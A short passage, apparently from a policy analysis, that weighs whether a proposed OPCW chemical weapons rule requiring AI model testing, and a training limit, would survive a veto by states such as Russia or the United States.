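The veto condition rules out the training limit in its present form. Of the essential scores, the least certain is the chemical weapons rule's score on the veto condition, because no government has had to take a position on the rule. Russia has opposed earlier extensions of the OPCW's work, and the United States might see a duty to test models as the kind of regulation that Trump rejects. A government could find out with little effort whether others would block the rule by circulating a draft decision before the next annual conference of the OPCW's members.
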